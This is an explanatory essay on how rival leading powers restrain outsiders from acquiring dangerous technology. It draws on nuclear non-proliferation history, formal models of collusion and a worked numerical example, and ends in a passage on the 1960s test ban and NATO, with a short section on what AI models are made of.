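# How Agreements Between Leading Powers Restrain the Spread of Dangerous Technology to Others

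## What leading powers can do to outsiders, and what they need to agree on

Non-proliferation is the effort to stop *proliferation*, the spread of a dangerous technology to new holders. Governments have attempted it with nuclear weapons, missiles and poison gas, and some people now propose it for advanced artificial intelligence. Usually, only a few states lead the effort. These *leading powers* hold most of the technology, or most of the means to deny it to others. An *outsider* is a state, company or group that is not a party to the leading powers' agreement, or that had no say in it. Leading powers are often rivals. When rivals work together to restrain others, political scientists call it *collusion*, though the term need not imply wrongdoing.

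Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 25 more states might have the bomb within a decade. Nine states have it today, and *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021) reports that most observers give much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. This comparison slightly overstates the treaty's effect, because Kennedy was giving a warning, and earlier that year the US Defense Department had predicted only eight new nuclear states. Six have built weapons since (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), although this took four decades and South Africa later dismantled its own.

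### Holding back and withholding

Two rival powers can promise each other to limit their own weapons, as the United States and Russia did in New START, which capped their nuclear arsenals until it expired in February 2026. They can also promise each other to keep a technology from everyone else. Agreements that restrain outsiders rest on this second promise, which powers can keep without limiting their own weapons at all. For much of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked to deny the bomb to other states while they built tens of thousands of warheads for themselves.

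Leading powers can in some ways more easily promise to withhold technology from others than to limit their own arms, because neither has to give up weapons or let the other's inspectors into its bases. But each has to trust that the other will not arm an ally or sell the technology for profit.

Outsiders tend to ask leading powers both to end their arms race and to disarm. Article VI of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA) commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" towards both goals. Many states without the bomb regard this commitment as part of what they were promised in return for not acquiring nuclear weapons. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, judges that the superpowers never honoured it and adds that this failure has been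 a sticking point at every conference to review the treaty. UNODA recorded "growing frustration" on this point among the non-nuclear states at a preparatory meeting in 2024.

The review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. Negotiators had already weakened the draft by deleting, among other things, a reference to Iran's "non-compliance" and a direct call on Washington and Moscow to start talks on a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failure to deadlock over Iran, an outsider, while Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) cites differing views on disarmament, which concerns the powers' own arsenals.

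### Four instruments

*Supply denial* means refusing to sell or share the materials, equipment or knowledge that an outsider needs. It works best at a *chokepoint*, a needed input with so few suppliers that they can withhold it. Nuclear fuel was once a chokepoint. Verdier writes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a de facto monopoly on it until 1977 and demanded the same full inspections from buyers outside the treaty as from its members, which removed any advantage in staying out.

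Denying supply to an outsider works only if the second power also refuses the sale. The outsider loses little if there is *backfilling*, in which one supplier or patron provides what another has cut off. A supplier's readiness to step in can be enough to weaken the denial. In 2014 the United States wanted a binding promise from Vietnam not to enrich uranium, a process that can yield bomb material. It settled for a non-binding statement because Japan and Russia would both sell reactors with fewer conditions, according to Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) in *The End of Inhibition?*. Japan is an American ally, so a rival's agreement to refuse is not always enough. An American refusal alone now denies a buyer rather little, since the United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia together supplied nineteen, according to a count cited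 in the same article.

*Coercion* means threatening or imposing a penalty, from lost aid and sanctions up to military force. It requires the second power not to compensate the target for its losses or protect it. A state with a powerful patron can pursue nuclear weapons under that patron's protection, which the political scientist Vipin Narang calls "sheltered pursuit." Trade can provide weaker shelter. Anderson and colleagues point out that Iran kept selling oil to China under American sanctions, and that by 2022 it was selling more than in 2017, when no such sanctions applied.

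*Inducement* is a benefit that a power offers in return for restraint, such as a security guarantee, aid or access to civilian technology. It requires the least cooperation from the second power, because a patron can protect its ally without anybody's permission. The second power only has to refrain from making the outsider a better offer with fewer conditions. The greater the danger an outsider faces, the more the patron must offer. In April 2023, with North Korea's arsenal growing, the United States promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. To Anderson and colleagues, it looks as if the United States had to offer more for a pledge it already had.

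Leading powers can also use sabotage or force, which, unlike coercion, can stop a program without changing the government's mind. Bombing an enrichment plant, for example, removes it at least until someone rebuilds it. For this to work, the second power must stand aside during the attack and not help with the rebuilding afterwards. An attack can also leave the attackers with less information about the program. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and further strikes followed in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Raises 'Proliferation' Fears Over Iran Sites* (2026) reports that international inspectors have had no access to some key facilities since the first of these attacks.

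### Three kinds of outsider

Some outsiders are allies or clients of one of the leading powers. That power has a great deal of influence over them because it supplies their protection and often their fuel and arms, while its rival has little. The natural bargain is for each power to discipline its own side. According to Verdier, the American security guarantee removed Norway's need for its own nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the Soviet guarantee did the same for most of Eastern Europe.

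An independent state has no patron it would be ruinous to anger. Both powers have some leverage over it, and each can undermine the other's. Sweden, for example, belonged to neither alliance. In 1963 Prime Minister Tage Erlander told the United States that Sweden could develop its own nuclear weapons "rather quickly and quite easily". He said the decision depended on whether West Germany acquired them, and he hoped an agreement among the great powers would make the choice unnecessary. Keeping West Germany, an American ally, from acquiring nuclear weapons could therefore also keep Sweden from developing them.

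Private developers and armed groups are harder to bargain with, because companies have no seat at treaty conferences and armed groups may be hard to locate. Short of sabotage or force, leading powers can reach them only through the *host state*, whose police, courts and licensing offices have authority over them. In the 1970s, as Mark Hibbs recalls in Squassoni's collection, a scientist serving the Pakistani nuclear programme stole enrichment know-how from a civilian project in the Netherlands. The theft helped Pakistan build the bomb, and the laboratory would have been under Dutch law whatever Washington and Moscow had agreed. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, tries to close this gap by requiring every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by private groups, but it leaves enforcement to each government.

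### The treaty, the inspectors and the Security Council

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify. Article I forbids these five to transfer the weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including allies, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. The other members agree not to receive or make them (Article II) and to accept inspections (Article III). In return, Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them help with it. Squassoni counts 191 parties to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty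 sets no penalty for a breach and cannot bind a state that stays out. It still restricts supplies to such a state, because Article III bars members from providing nuclear material or specialised equipment to any non-nuclear-weapon state, even for peaceful use, unless inspections cover the material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out those inspections as part of its *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting it uses to check that nobody turns civilian nuclear technology to weapons. India did so in 1974, when it exploded a device made with a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied under peaceful-use agreements. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors verify the declaration. An additional protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places, which helps them search for undeclared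 material. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 182 had comprehensive agreements, and 137 of those also had the protocol. The agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those 137. Inspectors cannot enter a site if the state refuses. In June 2026 four Western governments stated in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) that Iran had kept the agency out of its most sensitive sites for a year, leaving 440 kg of highly enriched uranium unverified.

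The IAEA's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council. Article 41 of the UN Charter, in *Chapter VII: Action with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, lets the Council call on all UN members to apply measures short of armed force, up to a complete break in economic relations. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. The Council can therefore act against an outsider only if none of the five objects, and any of them can veto measures against a client as easily as measures against itself.

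When the leading powers fall out, a veto can block action that most of the Security Council supports. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to extend for a year the mandate of the experts who monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Eleven members had voted in favour, two more than the minimum. According to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), the powers also disagree about whether the sanctions still exist. Britain calls them binding on every UN member, while Russia and China hold that they lapsed in October 2025. The committee in charge of the sanctions has no chair and cannot work.

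### What an AI model is made from

A developer trains an AI model by running an algorithm over a very large body of data, often on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a set of *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this process uses, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

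Some of these ingredients are easier to withhold than others. Advanced chips are physical objects made in a handful of factories, so the United States has made them the main target of its export controls. Algorithms and much of the data spread through published papers, the internet and people who know them. Weights are a computer file, and a thief who copies it has the whole model, whereas a bomb-maker needs fresh uranium or plutonium for each weapon. Anyone can download and run the weights of an *open-weight model*, and after that a supplier can withhold little except the chips.

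### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models treat governments as players with defined payoffs and derive the conditions under which leading powers can restrain other states. Coe and Vaynman (2015), for instance, conclude that coercing a few states is feasible for superpowers only if most others comply willingly. A model cannot show that real governments ever met its conditions, and its conclusions depend a good deal on what the modeller leaves out. Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player, which is reasonable for studying how they handled outsiders but cannot explain why rivals would act together.

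Archives are better evidence of motive because they record what officials told each other in private. But they cover few cases well, and historians still disagree about why the superpowers colluded. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to France's quarrel with NATO and to the Sino-Soviet split. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in a discussion ISSF published, gives more weight to Soviet concern about West Germany and to the nuclear parity the superpowers had reached.

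Statistical studies compare many states over decades and give averages, but these are subject to selection bias because powers choose which states to press. Pressure will look useless if they mostly press the most determined governments, and stronger than it is if they press only where they expect to win. A threat that stops a government from ever starting a programme may leave no case to count. The sample is also small, since only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons.

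The evidence on AI so far consists of a few years of chip controls, some talks between Washington and Beijing, and several draft agreements. These show what governments have tried and how outsiders first responded. It is too early to tell whether they will keep any outsider from having a dangerous capability for long.

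## Theory: why rivals would cooperate, and when their pressure should work

Rival powers have a reason not to restrain outsiders together. A state that one rival wants to keep from getting nuclear weapons may be a useful ally to the other, and more useful if it has them. A theory of joint restraint has to explain what the rivals gain that outweighs the benefit of a better-armed ally, and why the outsiders then give way.

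### Coercing a few when most are willing

Coe and Vaynman offer an answer in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Their game-theoretic model combines two popular readings of the NPT, each of which they think is incomplete. In the *cartel* reading, the superpowers imposed an unequal treaty on everyone else. In the *grand bargain* reading, the other states gave up the bomb in return for the treaty's promises on peaceful technology and disarmament. Coe and Vaynman use the model to work out what each government does when all of them are responding as well as they can to the others.

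The players are two superpowers and the many states that have no nuclear weapons. Each non-nuclear state decides whether to remain one, and the superpowers decide whether to take on the burden of coercing those that refuse. Most non-nuclear states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they comply willingly. A few, the potential "spoilers", want nuclear weapons whatever the wider consequences.

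In this setting, neither a bargain nor force is enough alone. A bargain does not stop the spoilers, and each spoiler that succeeds gives its neighbours a reason to follow. Force without a bargain would require the superpowers to coerce nearly every state, which they do not have the means to do. Combining the two can work because when most states comply willingly, only a few are left to coerce, and coercing those few assures the others that restraint will not leave them at a disadvantage. The historian Hal Brands, reviewing the article in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), identifies this assurance as crucial to restraint.

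The superpowers have to coerce jointly so that they can share the burden and so that neither can exploit the other. If Washington had pressed its allies hard while Moscow quietly armed one of its own, the United States would have strained its alliance while the Soviet one grew stronger. Coe and Vaynman prefer the word "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and imposed its burdens on certain other states.

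Other scholars had already questioned how much of a bargain there was. Eliza Gheorghe, reviewing new archival work in *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015), cites Dane Swango's finding that the United States conceded little in the treaty's article on peaceful technology. It kept deciding whom to help according to its broader interests. Francis Gavin, who introduces the same collection, doubts that either superpower took its promises on technology and disarmament very seriously.

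This weakens the usual account of the grand bargain more than it weakens the model. Most states could still comply willingly if they mainly wanted their neighbours to stay unarmed. But it suggests that outsiders may care more about the leading powers keeping weapons from others than about what those powers give them.

### How the superpowers came to want this

In the 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union competed to spread nuclear technology. Colgan and Miller (2019), in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states whose loyalty it has to keep. Soviet attempts to shame the United States prompted Atoms for Peace, an American programme to share civilian nuclear technology with clients and possible clients. The Soviet Union then started its own programme to try to offer more. The two worked together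 to create the IAEA only after this sharing had begun to endanger their dominance over the states they were courting.

Competition for clients can therefore spread a technology that both competitors would prefer to keep scarce. If this sequence is typical, leading powers will tend to start cooperating late, after their rivalry has helped some outsiders get closer to acquiring it.

Coe and Vaynman make a similar argument about the weapons themselves. In their view, the superpowers could have pushed for a non-proliferation treaty in the 1950s, but each still hoped to gain by letting certain clients have the bomb. Both learned otherwise from France and China, which became harder for their patrons to manage once they had nuclear weapons because, as an early draft of the article put it, "states could substitute nuclear weapons for their patronage". Each superpower then had a reason to restrain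 its own side, and enforcement began to look worthwhile.

In *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how earlier cooperation fits into this account, since the superpowers had created the IAEA by 1957. Colgan and Miller's work suggests that the agency required much less of the superpowers than denying the bomb to their own allies, because it put conditions on sharing nuclear technology, which both intended to keep doing.

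Miller (2015), Colgan's co-author, raises a more serious challenge in a draft titled *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*. Miller doubts that an ally's bomb is a clear loss to the United States. It helps to deter a common enemy and may free American forces for use elsewhere. Stopping it can also damage the alliance or require expensive new promises of protection. An enemy's bomb brings no such benefits, and pressure to stop it puts no alliance at risk. A government that judged each case separately would therefore oppose its enemies' programmes and tolerate some of its allies'.

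On this view, a government wants a ban that applies to every state only if it believes in *nuclear dominoes*, the idea that one state's bomb makes other states much more likely to build their own. Miller argues that China's 1964 test created this belief in Washington. China was the first nuclear state in its region, which gave its neighbours new reasons to arm. Because it was also poor, many other governments could conclude that they too were able to build a bomb.

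Miller accepts that the United States wanted to keep influence over its allies, but he thinks a motive that changes so slowly cannot explain a sudden change of policy. The disagreement matters for predicting when the cooperation will end. Coe and Vaynman's explanation implies that the cooperation should weaken when a leading power stops valuing control over its allies, while Miller's implies that this should happen when a leading power comes to believe it can let one friend arm without others following.

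Americans are now debating something close to this. The United States has long protected partners that renounce nuclear weapons, and Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, dates the re-examination of that arrangement to Donald Trump's first administration. Chatham House's *Why America may be triggering a new era of nuclear proliferation* (2025) warned that Washington might abandon non-proliferation as a principle altogether. Dalton (2026) opposes letting friendly states acquire nuclear weapons and objects that advocates rarely address the consequences of a world with more nuclear states.

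### Whom to pay, whom to threaten and whom to leave out

Verdier, who treats the powers as a single player, works out how they should spend their resources to buy restraint from everyone else.

The sellers come in pairs of local rivals, such as Brazil and Argentina. Each pair is in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both would be better off if neither armed, yet each does better by arming no matter what the other does. Building the weapon costs *c*. If only one state arms, it gains *z* and its rival loses *z*, so *z* measures how fierce the rivalry is. If both arm, neither gains an advantage and each has paid *c*.

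The powers can change this choice by offering a reward *a* for joining the treaty, and by threatening a penalty *d* for staying out and a penalty *s* for joining and then cheating. Cheating goes undetected with probability *q*.

Take a state whose rival is going to arm. If it joins and complies, it ends up with −*z* + *a*. If it refuses and arms too, it ends up with −*c* − *d*. It will join only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means that

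*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

The condition is the same if the rival complies. The powers must offer more where the rivalry is fierce and can offer less where the weapon is expensive or the penalty for staying out is heavy.

They also have to stop members from cheating. If they pay the smallest reward that works, the penalty for cheating must be

*s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d*

This penalty grows quickly as inspection gets worse, because the fraction *q*/(1 − *q*) equals 1 when half of all cheats escape and 4 when four in five do. The last term means that a heavier penalty for staying out requires a heavier penalty for cheating as well. Verdier explains that threats bring in states that find compliance burdensome, and these states have the most reason to cheat once inside.

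The powers can offer every state the same treaty, negotiate separate deals, or combine the two. A single treaty takes less negotiation, but its reward must satisfy the most reluctant state it covers, so all the others receive more than they need. Separate deals let the powers give each state only what it needs to comply, but each deal has to be negotiated. The combination that requires the least in rewards and negotiation uses the treaty alone for states that would give up little by complying, and adds tailored deals for those that would give up a moderate amount.

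Some states would demand more for abstaining than their abstention is worth to the powers. The powers do better to leave these states out of the agreement and impose the penalty *d* on them. The penalty will not change these states' minds, but without it, states that had joined partly to avoid it would have less reason to stay.

Verdier sorts real countries the same way. Mexico, Senegal and Morocco ratified the NPT quickly on its standard terms. South Korea dropped its plan to buy a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies and promised to keep its troops in place. Israel, India and Pakistan are among the states left out.

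Verdier then tests the model on when countries ratified, up to 2002. At any given time, a state with an enduring rival was 41 per cent less likely to ratify than a similar state without one. A superpower's defence guarantee made ratification 71 per cent more likely. The exception was Latin America, where members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, ratified more slowly than others, and Verdier admits he has no ready explanation for this.

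These results show which states joined the treaty, which is only loosely related to which states refrained from pursuing nuclear weapons. Libya, Iran, Iraq and North Korea all signed it and, according to Verdier, later began to cheat.

One of Verdier's predictions also fits his model badly. He expects more states to stay out of the treaty when the powers find it harder to punish them, but the model implies that the powers should then reward more states for joining. His prediction holds only if the powers leave their rewards unchanged, which he argues they did from 1977 to 1991, when the main nuclear suppliers had fallen out. States ratified the treaty in those years at about half the rate of the periods before and after. However, the suppliers reconciled just as the Cold War ended, so we cannot tell from the data whether their reconciliation or the end of the Cold War revived the treaty.

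### A worked example

The numbers in this example are the author's illustration, not estimates. Suppose an outsider values a weapon at 10. Each of two powers can impose a penalty of 6, and the outsider thinks each has a 0.9 probability of doing so. The expected penalty is then 5.4 (0.9 × 6) from one power and 10.8 from both. Because 10.8 is slightly more than the weapon's value, the outsider forgoes the weapon.

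| What the outsider expects | Expected cost of building, compared with abstaining | Inducement needed to make it abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers punish | 10.8 | None |
| One punishes and the other stands aside | 5.4 | More than 4.6 |
| One punishes and the other makes good half the damage | 2.7 | More than 7.3 |
| Both punish, but with probability 0.8 | 9.6 | More than 0.4 |
| Both punish, and there is one chance in ten that the full penalties apply even if it abstains | 9.6 | More than 0.4 |

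If one power leaves, the threat loses half its value. If that power also backfills, the threat falls to a quarter of its original value, and the remaining power has to offer almost three quarters of what the weapon is worth. Even the joint threat has only a small margin, since it fails if the probability of punishment drops below about 0.83.

In the last row, abstaining carries an expected penalty of 1.2, because the outsider may suffer the full penalty of 12 even if it complies. Subtracting this from 10.8 leaves 9.6. A threat influences the outsider only through the difference between what it expects if it builds and what it expects if it abstains, so doubts about whether compliance will bring relief weaken the threat just as doubts about punishment do.

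The powers also have a budget. A small example illustrates Coe and Vaynman's result. Suppose there are twenty outsiders, each one's abstention is worth 1 to the powers together, and coercing a state costs them 2. Coercing all twenty would cost 40 for a gain of 20. But if sixteen would abstain in return for a benefit that costs the powers 0.5 per state, the powers could spend 8 on those benefits and 8 on coercing the other four, a total of 16 for the same gain of 20.

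By themselves, the four do not seem worth coercing, because the powers would spend 8 on abstentions worth 4. If the other sixteen would hold back anyway, the powers should leave the four alone and come out 8 ahead instead of 4. Coercing the four is worthwhile only if more than eight of the sixteen would otherwise follow them.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the superpowers coerce the hard cases because other states' restraint depends on it. In Verdier's model, they leave the hard cases out, which makes sense because he assumes that each state worries about a single rival, so one state's bomb cannot set off a wider chain. Which policy is better therefore depends a good deal on how far proliferation spreads from one state to the next.

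### Six conditions to look for

The models and the example suggest that joint pressure on an outsider should work under the following conditions, which can each be checked against real cases.

1. The powers share an interest in keeping this particular outsider unarmed. If they do, each should be willing to restrain its own friends. A general dislike of proliferation may not be enough. Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68*, cites research by Balazs Szalontai showing that the Soviet Union refrained from criticising India's nuclear test of 1974. West Germany, Moscow's main concern, had by then signed the NPT, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

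2. The outsider depends on the powers for something that it would find hard to replace, such as protection, fuel or trade. Dependence determines how large the penalty can be. Bell and colleagues (2023) attribute much of America's past success to its military and economic strength and its position in civilian nuclear energy, which together let it change what other governments stood to gain or lose.

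3. Nobody backfills, neither the second power nor any third state with the means to replace what the powers withhold.

4. The powers detect the programme early enough to act on it. Bas and Coe model a state that can see a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly and, without a deal, waits until success seems imminent before attacking. Sometimes the rival finishes first and takes it by surprise. At other times the watching state may start a war by mistake, against a programme that was less advanced than it feared.

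5. The powers can afford enforcement, which mostly means that few outsiders need coercing. In the example they could coerce six of the twenty states and still come out ahead, but a seventh would put them at a loss.

6. The outsider believes that compliance will end the pressure and bring whatever the powers have promised. Bell and colleagues trace the credibility of American promises to a long-standing domestic consensus on non-proliferation, which they think is eroding. A government that expects the next president to tear up a deal has less reason to accept it.

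Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. If each power could impose a penalty of 8, the outsider in the example would still abstain at a probability of 0.7, because the combined expected penalty would be 11.2. A very dependent state may therefore yield to threats that might not be carried out. Even certain punishment may not move a state that needs little from either power. Pressure may still work when one condition is unmet, and counting the conditions that hold in a case would tell us little unless we also knew roughly how strongly each one holds.

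### Where the models are weakest

American presidents have differed considerably in the priority they gave non-proliferation, whereas the reasoning so far assumes that each government is a single actor with stable aims. Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being" (quoted by Brands in *Article Review Forum 68*). Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued non-proliferation mainly when nothing more urgent was at stake. A model that assigns a fixed value to each abstention leaves out these shifts in priority, so it will tend to overstate how reliable the powers are in a crisis.

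An outsider's leader who gives way to foreign pressure may suffer politically at home, especially if the concession is public. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argues that governments caught with a weapons programme are more likely to comply if they can deny ever having broken the rules. Such denials are possible because most nuclear technology has peaceful uses. Even an accurate public accusation can therefore make compliance harder to obtain, and the powers may do better to confront an outsider quietly and let it keep denying the violation.

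Verdier also assumes that everyone knows what the weapon costs and how much each state wants it. In practice, an outsider has reason to exaggerate its interest, since a government that seems determined to build the bomb can demand more for giving it up. The powers can then overpay a state that was bluffing or underestimate one that was not. In the worked example, a threat worth 10.8 fails if the outsider privately values the weapon at 12. Because the model assumes this information is known, its threats never fail by surprise, although real attempts at coercion often do.

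Verdier also assumes that threats are credible. He explains that if threats were free, the powers could "threaten a hellish punishment and extract compliance at no cost", so he makes every threat costly to issue. This keeps the mathematics sensible but sets aside a difficult practical problem, because an outsider has to judge whether both rivals will still be willing to act several years from now.

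Coe and Vaynman explain why rivals would act together, but only for a world with two superpowers. In *Article Review Forum 68*, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asks whether a rising power such as China would share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding with Washington. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that all three nuclear superpowers would still benefit from cooperation, although it also describes a looming arms race among them that erodes the existing system. A third power makes joint pressure more fragile even if it never punishes anyone. If it offset half the penalties imposed by the other two in the example, the threat would fall from 10.8 to 5.4, the same drop as if one of the original pair withdrew.

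Finally, the models divide states into those that have the bomb and those that do not, but many governments have deliberately stayed in between. A state can acquire most of what it needs for a weapon and then stop. This keeps the choice open and may be enough to win concessions. Leading powers can also accept less than abstention. Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, discussed in *Article Review Forum 68*, shows that when the United States failed to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, it pressed them to keep the weapons secret and untested. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, all three cases are failures of enforcement, but the United States still got something it wanted, because an undeclared bomb gives a state's neighbours less reason to build their own.

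## The archival record: the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1963 to 1975

The United States and the Soviet Union spent much of the 1960s discussing how to keep nuclear weapons from other states. American proposals for joint action against China's nuclear programme failed, but talks on a general treaty produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the two governments drafted together and most other states joined. Historians can follow both efforts in declassified documents, but most of these are American, so they often show Soviet thinking only through what Soviet officials chose to tell Americans.

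### Asking Moscow for help against China

President Kennedy feared that a Chinese bomb would upset world politics intolerably. According to Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), he told his National Security Council in January 1963 that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay the Chinese bomb. The Soviet Union looked like a possible partner because it had fallen out with China. It had helped the Chinese programme in the 1950s, but this cooperation began to break down in June 1959, and Moscow ended its help without delivering the sample bomb it had promised.

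By 1963 the superpowers had little left to withhold from China, because Moscow had already cut off its nuclear aid and the United States did not trade with it. In April the US Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China into signing a test ban, ranging from propaganda and sabotage to a naval blockade, bombing and even a tactical nuclear weapon. The chiefs doubted that force made sense, since China might sign and then cheat, and an American attack could start a wider war. But they thought Soviet cooperation could "well be the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". The United States could bomb China without Soviet aircraft, but it needed Moscow not to protect China.

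McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, raised the subject in May with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who turned the conversation to West Germany. Washington was proposing a *multilateral force* (MLF), a fleet carrying nuclear missiles under NATO's control, partly to give the West Germans a say in nuclear weapons. Dobrynin said this plan made it no easier for Moscow to deal with China's ambitions. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the MLF, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the allies were too deeply involved in it.

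Kennedy tried again in July, when Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate the test ban. On 15 July the president instructed him to tell the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that even a small Chinese force "could be very dangerous to us all". Kennedy also wanted Harriman to explore whether Khrushchev would help to limit or prevent China's nuclear programme and whether he was willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant a military strike or had nothing definite in mind.

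Khrushchev was not interested. He played down his quarrel with Beijing and would not isolate China while France also rejected the test ban. He also predicted that China would become "more restrained" once it had nuclear weapons. Three days later, Harriman reported in a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* that he had raised China whenever possible, "so far without anything to show for it".

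Khrushchev was probably more worried than he admitted. In September the State Department's intelligence bureau judged that the Soviet leadership clearly opposed a Chinese bomb (Hughes, 1963, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). But a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off talks in Moscow on the two parties' ideological quarrel. Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev was reluctant to work with the Americans to stop the bomb because any leak about such talks would have damaged his standing among communists. Two powers can thus agree that an outsider should stay unarmed and still fail to act, because one of them does not want its own followers to see it helping the other.

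American officials also looked for ways to act without the Soviet Union. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites with American transport. Kennedy asked whether planes flying to a site as distant as Baotou might be shot down. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then studied the options in detail and concluded that a successful attack might delay China's nuclear program by four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground. An attack could also provoke retaliation against Taiwan. Johnson expected China to be a cautious nuclear power, which made these risks harder to justify.

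Johnson also warned that the United States might not have found every target. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. China was in fact enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant that Johnson thought might never be finished. The Lanzhou plant had produced its first satisfactory bomb material in January 1964, so a raid on Baotou alone would have missed the main target.

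On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that letting China test was better than launching an unprovoked attack alone. The advisers still wanted to ask Moscow about a joint warning or even joint military action. When Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, ten days later, Dobrynin seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had "no importance against the Soviet Union or against the U.S." China exploded its first device on 16 October.

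Soviet leaders later became much more alarmed, and by August 1969 they were far more worried about China's weapons than President Nixon was. That month, during fighting on the Chinese border, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear capability, though Burr and Richelson are unsure whether it meant to carry out the threat. Both superpowers had considered using force, but in different years, and Moscow's threat came almost five years after the first Chinese test.

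### What the test ban could do to China and France

Harriman did return with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but permits them underground. It binds only its members, and China and France refused to join.

Harriman had a theory about how the treaty might still put pressure on China, but he thought it too vague to guide his negotiating. He suspected that Khrushchev wanted nearly every country to sign so that China would stand alone on an issue poorer countries felt strongly about, because China and the Soviet Union were competing for influence in those countries. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined, China would come under extremely great pressure from the developing world, especially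 Africa.

The plan needed France to join the test ban, since China would not be isolated if a leading Western power also stayed out, but France never joined. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Khrushchev agreed to drop France from the list of original signatories only after Harriman accepted that it was important for France to join later.

According to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), China's ambassador in Warsaw complained on 7 August that the nuclear powers could use the test ban treaty to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" while the United States went on making weapons and testing them underground.

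The test ban made testing more embarrassing for China and France but did not deprive them of anything they needed to test. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The ban restricted its members more, because they had to test underground, which takes more preparation. A member could still carry out a first test underground, as India did in 1974.

### West Germany and NATO's nuclear weapons

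Ireland proposed a general treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961. The superpowers agreed on the principle but disagreed about what it should mean for NATO.

The United States had begun to share some of its nuclear weapons and knowledge with its allies after the crises of 1956 and 1957 shook the alliance. Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald, writes that American control over some of these weapons became dangerously weak, as a congressional committee found when it inspected European bases in 1960. The Soviet Union feared that sharing would eventually give West Germany a bomb, and the proposed Multilateral Force (MLF), a joint NATO nuclear force, seemed to bring this closer. The United States argued that the MLF would instead bind West Germany to NATO and remove its reasons to want its own bomb.

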